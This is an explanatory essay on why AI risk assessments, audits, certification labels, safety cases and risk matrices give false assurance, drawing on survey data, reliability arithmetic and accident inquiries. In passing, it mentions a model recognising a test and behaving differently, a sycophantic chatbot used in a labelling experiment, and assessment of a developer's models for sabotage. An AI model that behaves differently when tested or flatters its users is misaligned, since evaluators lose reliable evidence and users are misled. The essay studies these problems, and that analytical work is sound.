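# How AI Risk Assessments and Audits Fail, and How They Give False Assurance

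## What do AI risk assessments and audits claim, and what is false assurance?

AI risk assessments and audits are structured checks on an AI system, or on the organisation that builds or runs it. They are meant to let people who cannot examine the system themselves, such as customers, regulators, investors and job applicants, judge whether it is safe, fair or lawful. Accountants, aircraft certifiers and food inspectors have done comparable work for decades, but the practice is new in AI and its terms are loosely defined. Goodman and Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, complained that "audit" had no settled meaning and could refer in one law to a form that a company fills in about itself and in another to a rigorous review by outsiders with access to the data.

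### The main instruments

A risk assessment is a structured judgement of what harm a system could cause, how likely that harm is and how severe it would be. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, then reviewed the assessment. This example comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on the companies with the most capable ("frontier") models.

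Impact assessments cover a wider range of subjects. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) lists effects on equality, human rights, data protection and the environment among them. In Canada, most federal institutions must complete a scored questionnaire when they begin designing an automated decision system, and again before it goes into service. The score determines which extra duties apply, such as peer review or human intervention, according to Goodman and Trehu.

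An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have run such tests on models before release.

An audit is a systematic check against stated claims, standards or laws, and it ends in a reported conclusion. The draft of *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), from the international standards body ISO, calls it a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering objective evidence and judging how far the criteria are met. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, count a check as an audit only if someone intends to use it to hold somebody accountable. In a famous example, the news organisation ProPublica examined a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders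 more often than white ones.

Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a published standard. Companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. Auditors check whether management processes exist, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that the standard does not address how well staff understand their systems.

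A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power rely on safety cases. One for a chatbot might argue that the model gives no useful help with building a biological weapon for two reasons, each of which needs its own evidence: specialists who tried to extract such help failed, and filters block whatever the model might still produce.

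In practice, these instruments build on one another. An evaluation supplies evidence for a safety case, an auditor reviews the safety case, and a buyer relies on the audit. A flaw in the original evaluation can therefore undermine both the safety case and the audit, even if the people who wrote them did nothing wrong.

### Who counts as a third party

The ISO draft classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation. First-party audits are internal. Customers, or others with an interest in the organisation, conduct second-party audits. Third-party auditors, such as certification firms and government agencies, are independent of both the organisation and its customers, though the organisation often pays them.

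AI researchers use the same terms differently. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, call an auditor "second-party" if the company has hired it, and reserve "third-party" for journalists, academics and others who have no contract with the company. Birhane and colleagues class every auditor with a contract as internal, including the "independent auditors" in the EU's Digital Services Act. If a software vendor pays a firm to check its product, ISO therefore classes the firm as a third party, Costanza-Chock and colleagues class it as a second party, and Birhane and colleagues class it as internal.

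Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, marketed a study of its product as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit". Researchers objected in an open letter because the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors.

### Five places for an error to enter

Every assessment has a claim, a scope, a body of evidence, a conclusion and a reader. Things can go wrong at each.

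An assessment's claim is whatever the assessor sets out to check, and even a perfect result means little if the standard is weak. The US Federal Trade Commission often requires companies that settle privacy cases to obtain an outside assessment, but those assessments measure a company against its own goals rather than an external standard. Goodman and Trehu cite the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle on Google, which submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which courts had ruled against it several times, with some rulings suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

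The scope of an assessment is the system, version, risks, uses and period it covers. In 2020, two outside lawyers finished a civil rights audit of Facebook that covered only the United States, at a time when critics were attacking the company's record in other countries. An audit with a narrow scope can still be sound, but it is a mistake to treat its result as a verdict on the whole company or system.

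Audit evidence is always partial because auditors work with samples and have limited time. AI auditors often also lack access to what they need. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier models had the same access as ordinary users.

Assessments and audits infer conclusions from evidence, and those conclusions can claim more than the evidence supports. In one common version of this mistake, which Brundage and colleagues call "abstraction error," someone tests a part and draws a conclusion about the whole. There is a lot of room for this error. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model alone and 3% targeted the full system around it. An accurate conclusion may also become misleading within days or weeks, after an update to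 the model or the surrounding software.

Readers may also see very little of an audit. HireVue, another seller of hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, which reviewed documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results, but anyone who wanted to check the report against HireVue's marketing first had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

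### False assurance, false alarms and fraud

An assessment gives false assurance when it creates more confidence than its evidence supports, whether or not the system is actually safe. An inspector who passes a bridge after checking only the paint has given false assurance, even if the bridge stands for a century. The UK government's guide uses the term "justified trust" for confidence that the evidence does support.

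A false alarm is a finding that a system is dangerous or non-compliant when it is not. It can hold back a useful product or damage an honest company. False alarms also limit how far assessors can reduce false assurance just by being stricter, because a lower threshold for raising concerns will usually flag more good systems as well as more bad ones.

False assurance, unlike fraud, does not require an intention to deceive. An honest company, a competent auditor and a hurried reader are enough to produce it. Part of the problem is what financial auditors call the "expectations gap" between the public's belief that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud and the auditor's more modest mandate. The gap is probably wider in AI. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's access, evidence and methods can justify. An auditor could rule out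 serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. Every current audit of a frontier developer therefore relies to some degree on the company's word.

False assurance arises in three ways, and one hypothetical case can illustrate them all. Suppose an auditor uses data on American applicants to test a program that ranks CVs, and reports no disparity between men and women.

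- **Misreading the result.** An employer takes the report to mean that the program is lawful in every respect, including its treatment of older and disabled applicants.
- **Applying it to something it does not cover.** A firm in Brazil relies on the same report, or the American employer goes on relying on it after the vendor has replaced the underlying model.
- **Trusting weak evidence.** The employer reads the report correctly and uses it only where it applies, but the vendor had picked the data, and the sample was too small to reveal a disparity.

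Real cases often involve more than one of these routes, but it helps to separate them because the remedies differ. Clearer wording might prevent the misreading, and an expiry condition might prevent the misapplication, but neither would fix a sample too small to show the fault.

### Audit-washing and the debate of 2022

Much of the present argument goes back to two papers from 2022. In one, Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, and Trehu, of the think tank the German Marshall Fund, popularised the worry about "audit-washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing". It means using a weak or narrow audit to claim compliance or safety that nobody has shown. They argue that as long as "audit" has no fixed meaning, a company can choose an undemanding audit, pass it, and get the credit the public gives to a demanding one. They hold that this can be worse than no audit, since it draws attention away from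 harms or even excuses them. They want lawmakers and the auditing profession to settle who audits, what they examine, why, and by what methods and standards.

The paper argues from cases and gives no estimate of how common audit-washing is. Its longest case, the Facebook audit, fits its thesis poorly. Both the auditors and the headlines were scathing. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, replied that the company would adopt more of the auditors' proposals, but not all of them. Facebook failed to follow through, but the audit can hardly have given many people false assurance. The Google and HireVue cases support the thesis better.

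Costanza-Chock and colleagues listed 438 people at 189 organisations who were involved in AI auditing, interviewed leading figures in the field, and received 152 replies to an anonymous survey, 56 of them from people who had worked on an audit. Only 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. About 77% said they checked a system's accuracy and fairness on data, while 51% said they checked whether people had a good way to report harm. Of the outside auditors hired by the company, 58% lacked access they needed, while none of the in-house auditors did.

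Four in five auditors said they had recommended changes that the company never made, and 65% said they could not get a commitment to fix problems within a set time. 82% of respondents wanted mandatory disclosure of at least the key results, but when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their process, only four supplied a link to actual audit results.

These are self-reports, mostly from the United States and Europe, and the breakdowns by type of auditor rest on 11 to 16 people per type. They describe conditions in which false assurance would be easy to produce, but the survey could not measure how often an audit had passed a bad system. Respondents split almost evenly on whether the law should define exactly what an audit involves, a disagreement that has lasted. Liz O'Sullivan, who then ran the audit firm Parity, feared that disingenuous businesses would rush in if the law required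 "audits" without defining them. Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA feared that a legal definition would be too narrow.

### The case for imperfect audits

Some dispute that a weak audit is worse than none. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, argues that audits can't guarantee accountability. They produce information that courts, regulators, journalists and citizens' groups must then understand and use. On this view, a flawed audit should be compared with what people would know without it.

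Some reviews and tests have led to changes. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review, the least independent kind, found that it discriminated against women. Brundage and colleagues note that government testers in Britain and America have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers on auditing from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and consultants, and concluded that only a subset of audits led to consequences such as a redesign, a recall or a change of policy.

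An audit's usefulness depends largely on what it found. In all the successes above, the audit found a fault. A crude test that finds a real fault is useful because others can confirm it. When a crude test finds nothing, the reader learns little, yet this is the result companies most want to announce. Diakopoulos's argument is strong for audits that find something and that outsiders can read, but much weaker when a system passes a confidential audit.

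### Where assessments are now required or promised

New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo an outside audit every year. Once the relevant duties take effect, the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to complete a conformity assessment, which checks a product against legal requirements before it reaches the market. California is still deciding how to implement SB 53, its frontier AI law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines that process. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, three US states have laid the groundwork for such audits of frontier models. The White House Accord of September 2026 promises voluntary independent assessments. Desai (2026),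 whose firm sells such services, sees a giant loophole in the accord (*Schellman CEO*). The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out a policy to build a market in outside assurance.

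## How far should a pass raise confidence, and how far does it?

As more laws and voluntary accords call for outside audits, more AI systems will come with a pass. How much confidence a pass deserves depends on how common unsafe systems are to begin with, what share of them the audit catches, and how often it fails a safe one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the three. There are also some experiments and many accident reports on how much confidence people actually place in a pass.

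### What a pass is worth

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 AI systems are unsafe. An audit that catches 60% of the unsafe systems fails 120 of them and passes the other 80. It also wrongly fails 10% of the 800 safe systems and passes the other 720. So 800 systems pass in all, and 80 of them, or 10%, are unsafe.

The pass halves the chance that a system is unsafe, from 20% to 10%, but a buyer who takes "passed" to mean "safe" will still be wrong one time in ten. A fail is more informative, because this audit is six times as likely to fail an unsafe system as a safe one, but only 2.25 times as likely to pass a safe system as an unsafe one. Of the 200 systems that fail, 120 are unsafe, so a fail triples the chance that a system is unsafe, to 60%.

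A system that passes the same audit is more likely to be unsafe when more systems are unsafe to begin with. If half of all systems are unsafe, 31% of those that pass will be unsafe. An audit can also look strict while providing no information about safety. If an auditor fails one system in ten at random, the systems that pass are, on average, as dangerous as unaudited ones.

For real AI audits, all three numbers are mostly guesswork, and pass rates aren't enough to work them out. In the example, 80% of systems pass, but 80% would also pass if the auditor failed one in five at random.

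### A thousand tests without a failure

Audits often rely on tests, and the best possible result of a test is that nothing fails. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give a simple model for judging such a result. If a program fails with probability p on each input, it gets through n independent inputs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this expression equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a run without failures. This rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

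After 1,000 tests without a failure, a failure rate as high as about 0.3% is still possible at 95% confidence. The "95%" means that a system with a failure rate above 0.3% would pass all 1,000 tests less than one time in twenty. At a rate of 0.3%, 10 million uses would produce about 30,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 1,000 tests are too few to show it.

By the same rule, a tester needs about three million tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one per million uses. That is feasible for a chatbot if software can grade the answers, but not if every test needs a biologist to spend an afternoon trying to extract dangerous advice.

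All this assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of one question are much weaker evidence than a thousand different questions. Resemblance matters because a program's reliability depends on its setting, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) stress in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to use a result from one setting to predict reliability in another.

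This assumption is hard to defend for AI models. Users ask things that no tester thought of, some deliberately look for failures, and a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Where any of this happens, the failure rate in use can be well above 3/n, and more tests of the same kind will not reveal it.

### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

Both 1993 papers were mainly about life-critical software, such as the programs that help to fly airliners. Such equipment must usually have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to check a system that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. With one copy on test, the expected wait for the first failure is about 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it is 114 years, and budgets rarely allow more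 than ten copies.

Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't make the method work. Butler and Finelli took data from six experimental programs and projected how quickly debugging would bring each one up to the standard. Finding just the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fix removes a rarer fault and improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a clean record from before the fix is weak evidence about the program after it. AI developers, who update their models often, face the same difficulty.

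Littlewood and Strigini also applied Bayes' rule to the problem. For an observer who starts with no view about a program and then sees it run for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is T/(T + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about a 10% chance of running for another year. For an even chance of a billion more hours, the observer must first see a billion hours without a failure.

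The only way round this is to start with a strong, justified belief that the program is reliable. A developer's track record is the obvious justification, but it gives only limited support. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe products in a row, that leaves about an 8% chance that the eleventh is not safe. Even this is optimistic, because it treats the new product as the same kind of thing as the old ones. Combining a good track record with clean tests helps, but by their reckoning not dramatically.

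By 2011, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the doubt had only moved to the test equipment and to the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each output is correct. This applies strongly to AI, where another model often does the grading. If the grader overlooks half of the failures, the rule of three gives half the limit it should, however many tests the developer runs.

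Littlewood and Strigini were also arguing against two groups of engineers. One group held that nobody can put a meaningful probability on design faults, and that trying invites self-delusion. The other agreed that extreme reliability could not be demonstrated, and concluded that regulators were right to certify software based on good development practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini replied that a claim that one set of practices is better than another is a claim about how often the resulting systems will fail. This seems right, and it matters for AI, where auditors often check a company's processes. A sound process is a reason for some confidence, but somebody still has to find out how often its products fail.

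### When an audit does more harm than good

An audit that keeps some unsafe systems off the market can still do net harm if it increases the use of the unsafe systems it misses.

Suppose that without an audit every system gets the same amount of use, and that a share u of them are unsafe. Total harm is then proportional to u. Now add an audit with catch rate s, and keep every unsafe system that fails out of use. The unsafe systems that remain make up a share (1 − s)u of the original total. If a pass multiplies the use of each one by m, total harm becomes proportional to (1 − s)um. This is greater than u whenever

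m > 1/(1 − s).

With a catch rate of 50%, harm rises if a pass more than doubles use. The share of unsafe systems cancels out, so it doesn't affect this threshold. The middle column below still assumes that 20% of systems are unsafe and that 10% of safe systems fail.

| Catch rate | Chance that a system that passes is unsafe | Harm rises if a pass multiplies use by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 1.1 |
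| 50% | 12% | 2 |
| 60% | 10% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 3% | 10 |

Audits never increase total harm if customers respond to a pass in proportion to the evidence. In the 60% case, a pass halves the risk of each use, and if customers then double their use, total harm still falls by 20%. Total harm can rise only if customers overreact or if the pass decides whether they use a system at all, as with a hospital that would not have bought any system without a certificate.

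The condition depends on several simplifications. The most doubtful is probably that unsafe systems stay out of use once they fail. If they keep a fraction r of their old use, the threshold drops to (1 − rs)/(1 − s). With a catch rate of 50% and half of the old use continuing, a pass does harm if it multiplies use by more than 1.5. If a fail has no effect, any increase in use does harm. This could happen, since companies do ignore auditors' recommendations.

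The formula also assumes that the unsafe systems an audit misses do as much harm per use as those it catches. An audit that misses only minor problems is safer than the threshold suggests, and one that misses the worst problems is more dangerous. Harm per use can also rise if a pass leads people to check a system's output less. If they use the system 1.5 times as much and each use does 1.5 times the harm, the effective multiplier is 2.25.

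The formula makes audits look worse than they are because it leaves out two effects. Companies that expect an audit may build safer systems in the first place. A pass also increases the use of safe systems, and the good they do may outweigh the harm the formula counts.

### Do labels raise trust in AI?

Few experiments have directly tested whether people overreact to a pass. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed a sample of 302 adults that matched the Swiss population by age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI in each. They then learned about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss seal, and rated the same AI again, assuming it had earned the label.

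Average trust rose from 49 to 58 in the high-stakes cases and from 67 to 73 in the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by about eight and five points respectively. About 71% of people said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if it had a label.

A credible audit should raise trust, so a rise doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. The rise is still worrying given the label's 35 criteria, which concern security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The researchers' example of reliability is that the provider must keep the service running, not that its answers must be accurate. Yet the median rating for medical diagnosis rose along with all the others.

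The researchers also interviewed 12 people. Some noticed that accuracy was missing and warned that the label could lead to "blind trust". Only two thought the "fair user interaction" criterion covered what they had expected from its name. One interviewee admitted they often didn't read such messages.

The survey asked about hypothetical systems. It also had no comparison group that gave a second rating without seeing a label, so some people may have raised their scores because they guessed what the researchers hoped for. A score on a trust scale isn't a probability, so nobody can say whether a nine-point increase was too much. Most importantly, the researchers did not vary the quality of the AI, so the results can't show whether a label would lead people to follow a bad system's advice.

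*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of software that gives investment advice, describes the evidence on labels as mixed and cites research that found no effect on trust. It also cites work from 2020 on a "trust tipping point", according to which labels raise trust in things that seem fairly untrustworthy but add nothing once trustworthiness is high. If this holds for AI, labels will increase use most for systems that people would otherwise have avoided. Some of those systems will deserve the extra use, but a mistaken pass would do more damage there than for a product that everyone already trusted.

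Stated trust may also be a poor guide to behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with its users. They saw either no label, a notice that it was an AI, a warning about its sycophancy, or a warning about the effects of sycophancy. Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by between a tenth and a fifth of a standard deviation, and made people slightly less keen to return to it. But the warnings had little effect on how far the chatbot's advice swayed people, and people who saw them felt just as understood by it.

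These labels were warnings, and a seal of approval may work differently. But the net-harm condition depends on what people do, and the experiment is a reason not to treat Scharowski and colleagues' nine points as a nine-point rise in use. Reliance on a certified system could grow by more or less than that.

*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of AI labels, reports a worry that technical metrics would overwhelm end users or fail to interest them, so adding more detail to the label may not help. Researchers could better test for false assurance by giving people a faulty AI system, putting a seal on it for a randomly chosen half of them, and counting how many bad recommendations each group accepts.

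### Checks that could not have found the problem

The people in these experiments were laypeople who had only just seen the label. Engineers and managers who commission a safety check know far more, but they too can become more confident than it warrants. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call an activity "probatively blind" if it creates confidence in safety out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. In the terms used above, the check's catch rate for the problem that matters is close to zero, but a pass still reassures people.

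Rae and Alexander listed every safety activity in the official reports on four disasters and near-disasters. They excluded activities that nobody had carried out, that had raised the alarm without prompting effective action, or that nobody had expected to reveal anything. People had relied on the remaining activities for information about safety, but none had changed a decision-maker's mind about the hazard that later caused the accident.

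Their plainest example is the battery of the Boeing 787. In January 2013, one 787 had a battery fire while parked in Boston, and another made an emergency landing after its battery failed in flight. The battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had scanned every battery for defects and rejected fewer than 1%. Investigators found many defects when they took apart batteries that had been in service. They also found that the scanner's resolution was too low to show such defects.

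GS Yuasa had also driven a nail through a cell to see whether a short circuit would spread, and concluded that it would not. It had documented only one such test, on a development version of the battery and below the maximum operating temperature. Thales, which designed the battery system, relied on that conclusion in its risk analysis. Boeing reviewed the analysis, and the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, reviewed Boeing's. The resulting estimate was that a cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours, but both incidents happened within the first 52,000.

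Each review made the conclusion look stronger without adding new evidence. The same can happen in AI as a claim passes from evaluation to safety case to audit.

In other cases a check did find signs of trouble, and people explained them away. On the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people, pressure readings indicated that the cement barrier in the well was leaking. The crew attributed the readings to a "bladder effect" that nobody had heard of, ran the test differently, and took the result as a pass. Repeating a test until it gives a pass can make even a good test unreliable. If an audit catches 60% of unsafe systems, and a company may try three times and keep the best result, the catch rate falls to 22%, assuming that each attempt is independent. This is tempting for AI developers because they can rerun an evaluation in an afternoon.

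Before the space shuttle Columbia's last flight in 2003, NASA staff calculated a 99% probability that a piece of insulating foam would stay in place. They had left out several known losses and had counted flights with no record of the foam's condition as flights without a loss. Investigators later put the chance of losing it at 10%. The foam broke off during launch and damaged the wing, and the shuttle disintegrated as it returned to Earth.

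The fourth case is a home insulation scheme that the Australian government launched in 2009, in which four installers died. Industry representatives had told officials about deaths from electrocution in New Zealand. A series of risk workshops followed, but the resulting risk register did not mention training or workplace safety. The risk assessment left the officials less aware of the danger than they had been before it.

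Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that produce blind checks:

- a strong prior belief that the system is safe
- a shift of attention from safety to compliance
- a definition of success as finding no problems
- a strong desire for certainty
- too little skill or information to do the check properly
- distance between the people who do the check and those who design or run the system
- a lack of time, money or willingness to act on bad news

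They offer these as cautious hypotheses, which is all the evidence supports. They chose four accidents because each had produced a detailed record, and they did not look at projects without accidents, so plenty of safe projects may also have met most of the seven conditions. The study shows that blind checks happen in expensive, closely regulated projects, but not how often.

Their working criterion, that a check left beliefs unchanged, also needs some care, because an excellent test of a system that everyone rightly considers safe won't change anyone's mind either. It is more useful to ask whether the check would have changed anyone's mind if the system had been dangerous. A CT scanner set to too low a resolution would not, even if the battery were defective.

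### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The government commissioned *The Nimrod Review* (2009) from the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who put much of the blame on a document meant to prevent such accidents.

This was the safety case that the aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up for the Ministry of Defence. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", so anyone who checked the entries as well as the conclusion could have seen that the work was unfinished. The exercise nonetheless gave people a false sense of security. In a 2013 speech to an oil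 and gas conference, Haddon-Cave described the result as a large amount of paper in which the aircraft was declared safe when it manifestly was not.

Haddon-Cave concluded that so much work on the Nimrod safety case achieved so little mainly because nearly everyone involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", since it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case became a paperwork exercise to confirm what they already believed.

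Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, and Littlewood and Strigini's arithmetic gives it some weight. But that arithmetic applies only if the future resembles the past, and by 2006 the Nimrod was ageing and had been extensively modified. The safety case was the best chance to find out whether the old record still applied, but it used that record as its starting point.

Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would look for danger instead of trying to prove its absence. Rae and Alexander agreed about the underlying problem but thought the new name would cause confusion. The armed forces still use safety cases and still call them that. The Military Aviation Authority's manual on them, *MASSC Issue 3*, now includes a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case.

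### From aircraft to AI

The arithmetic in this section applies to AI without changes, though nobody has good figures to put into it. The accident studies should be applied more cautiously. They examined what developers, contractors and regulators believed, so they are most relevant to an AI company reading its own safety case or an official reviewing it. They provide little evidence about how a seal affects shoppers who notice it.

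Some of Rae and Alexander's conditions exist in AI. Costanza-Chock and colleagues found that many outside auditors lack the access they need for a thorough check. A company about to release a model also has obvious reasons not to want bad news. But a new AI model has no 30-year record to make people complacent. Its developers can point only to earlier models, and a rival or a sceptical regulator can easily object that the new one is different.

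Mistakes can also be harder to discover in AI. Investigators could take apart the 787's batteries and see what the scanner had missed. When a hiring program unfairly rejects people, there is no damaged part to examine, and the applicants seldom learn why they were turned down. A mistaken pass could therefore go unnoticed for years, so the absence of a scandal is weaker evidence that such a program is safe than the absence of crashes is for an airliner.

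Rae and Alexander suggest looking for blind checks before a disaster reveals them, by counting how often safety work leads to a significant change in design or operation. In AI, only some tests and audits have led to changes.

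## How do scores, risk categories and questionnaires mislead?

Most people who rely on a risk assessment see only a summary, such as a colour, a level from one to four or a row of ticked boxes. Hiring audits add ratios and model tests add percentages, which have problems of their own. Any summary leaves information out, usually on purpose. A summary misleads when the method ranks a small risk above a large one, or when readers can't tell how little evidence supports the result.

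### From likelihood and severity to a colour

A risk matrix is a grid with the likelihood of a harm along one side and its severity along the other. The most common grid has five rows and five columns. The assessor chooses a category on each side and reads off the colour of the cell where they meet. JPT's *Risk management* describes a scheme for the petroleum industry in which green means acceptable, yellow means "monitor, reduce if possible", and red means somebody must act.

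Organisations use risk matrices in areas such as terrorism, road building and climate change, partly because national and international standards have encouraged them. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions. Cox therefore analysed them mathematically, comparing how a matrix ranks risks with how those risks rank by expected loss (likelihood multiplied by severity).

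Even the smallest possible risk matrix, a two-by-two grid, shows the problem. Likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, with a cut-off at 0.5. A risk is high if it is above both cut-offs, low if it is below both, and medium otherwise.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.02 | Medium | 0.0102 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.49 | Low | 0.2401 |

Risk A gets the higher rating, though B's expected loss is about 24 times greater. A manager who works down the list would spend money on A first.

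A two-by-two risk matrix can't reliably rank most pairs of risks. If risks are spread evenly over the grid, it is certain to rank a pair correctly only when one risk is in the highest-risk cell and the other is in the lowest, which is true of one pair in eight. Cox puts the share for typical matrices at less than 10% in some cases.

Risk matrices do worse when the likely harms are mild and the severe ones rare. Suppose that each risk's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. A low risk then has both values between 0.25 and 0.5, so its expected loss is at least 0.125. A medium risk has one value above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, so its expected loss is less than 0.125. Every medium risk is therefore smaller than every low one, and a manager would do better to choose between them at random. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for risks of this kind, and *Cox's risk matrix theorem and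 its implications for project risk management* (2009), from the management blog Eight to Late, describes the pattern as quite common. It seems likely in AI too, since chatbots often make small factual errors, while serious help with a weapon would be rare and catastrophic.

### Can better colouring fix it?

Cox also worked out that for a matrix to be even roughly right, every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green one. Eight to Late explains why this means a red cell cannot share an edge with a green cell. Risks with the same expected loss lie on a curve that slopes downwards across the grid, while the edges of cells are horizontal or vertical. A curve through the middle of a shared edge must therefore cut through both cells, so some green risks above it are larger than some red risks below it.

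Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix also meets the condition that a gradually growing risk should not jump from green to red without passing through another colour. In that colouring, the left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

Even this matrix can rate a larger risk yellow and a smaller one red. With cut-offs at one third and two thirds, a risk with likelihood 0.99 and severity 0.65 is yellow and has an expected loss of 0.64, while a risk with both values at 0.67 is red and has an expected loss of 0.45. Many organisations don't even colour their matrices consistently. JPT reports that in most of the papers it examined, some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

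Larger matrices can also mislead because many organisations score a risk by multiplying its likelihood and severity labels. The labels run from 1 to 5, but the categories they stand for often rise by multiples, so that each level of likelihood might be five times the one below. If severity also rises fivefold at each level, a risk with likelihood 5 and severity 1 scores 5, while a risk with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6. But the expected loss is 625 units for the first risk and 125 for the second. Adding the labels would have ranked the two risks correctly.

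### How people read a matrix

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments on whether readers cope with such scales. The experiments involved 2,699 people in the UK and used made-up flood risks and the likelihood categories of the government's National Risk Register. The main test was 18 questions that required people to compare risks, such as deciding which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more.

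In the first experiment, 1,426 people each saw a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. Every group's average score was between 7.2 and 7.8 out of 18. Only the logarithmic matrix group scored significantly higher than the text group, and the difference was small.

The second experiment varied the labels as well. Half of its 1,273 participants saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before. On average, people got 7.6 questions right with the ordinary labels and 10.4 with the multiplied labels. The gap remained when the researchers dropped the questions that people could answer just by reading the multiplied labels.

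The labels mattered far more than the picture. Scores averaged 9.3 with the logarithmic matrix and 9.1 with the standard one, while one group that saw only text, with the multiplied labels explained in a legend, scored 10.9. The UK used the new shape in its 2020 National Risk Register, according to *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from Cambridge's Winton Centre, where most of the researchers worked, but on this evidence new numbers on the axes would have helped more than the new shape.

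The participants were members of the public, and they never had to compare more than two risks at once. In the first experiment, the format made no difference to people who had used matrices before, but there were too few of them to draw a firm conclusion. The study is good evidence of how occasional readers understand a matrix, but weaker evidence of how professionals do. Even with the best design, people got about seven of the 18 comparisons wrong.

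### The case for keeping them

The risk specialist Julian Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices mainly because the process of filling them in is useful. Matrices start a discussion, which Talbot thinks is sometimes worth more than the rating, keep a workshop on track, and direct managers to the top risks. Talbot accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. In a reply to Cox and other critics, Talbot largely agrees with their findings but objects that they study the matrix in isolation from the information people put into it, and so learn little about how it works in practice.

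This is a fair point about the two-by-two example, since a sensible team would notice that risk B was nearly as likely as A and much more severe. It is less convincing as a general defence. The officials behind Australia's home insulation scheme held a series of risk workshops, and the resulting register still left out workplace safety. A team can also discuss risks well without rating them by colour, and when it does use colours, people who missed the discussion will see only those.

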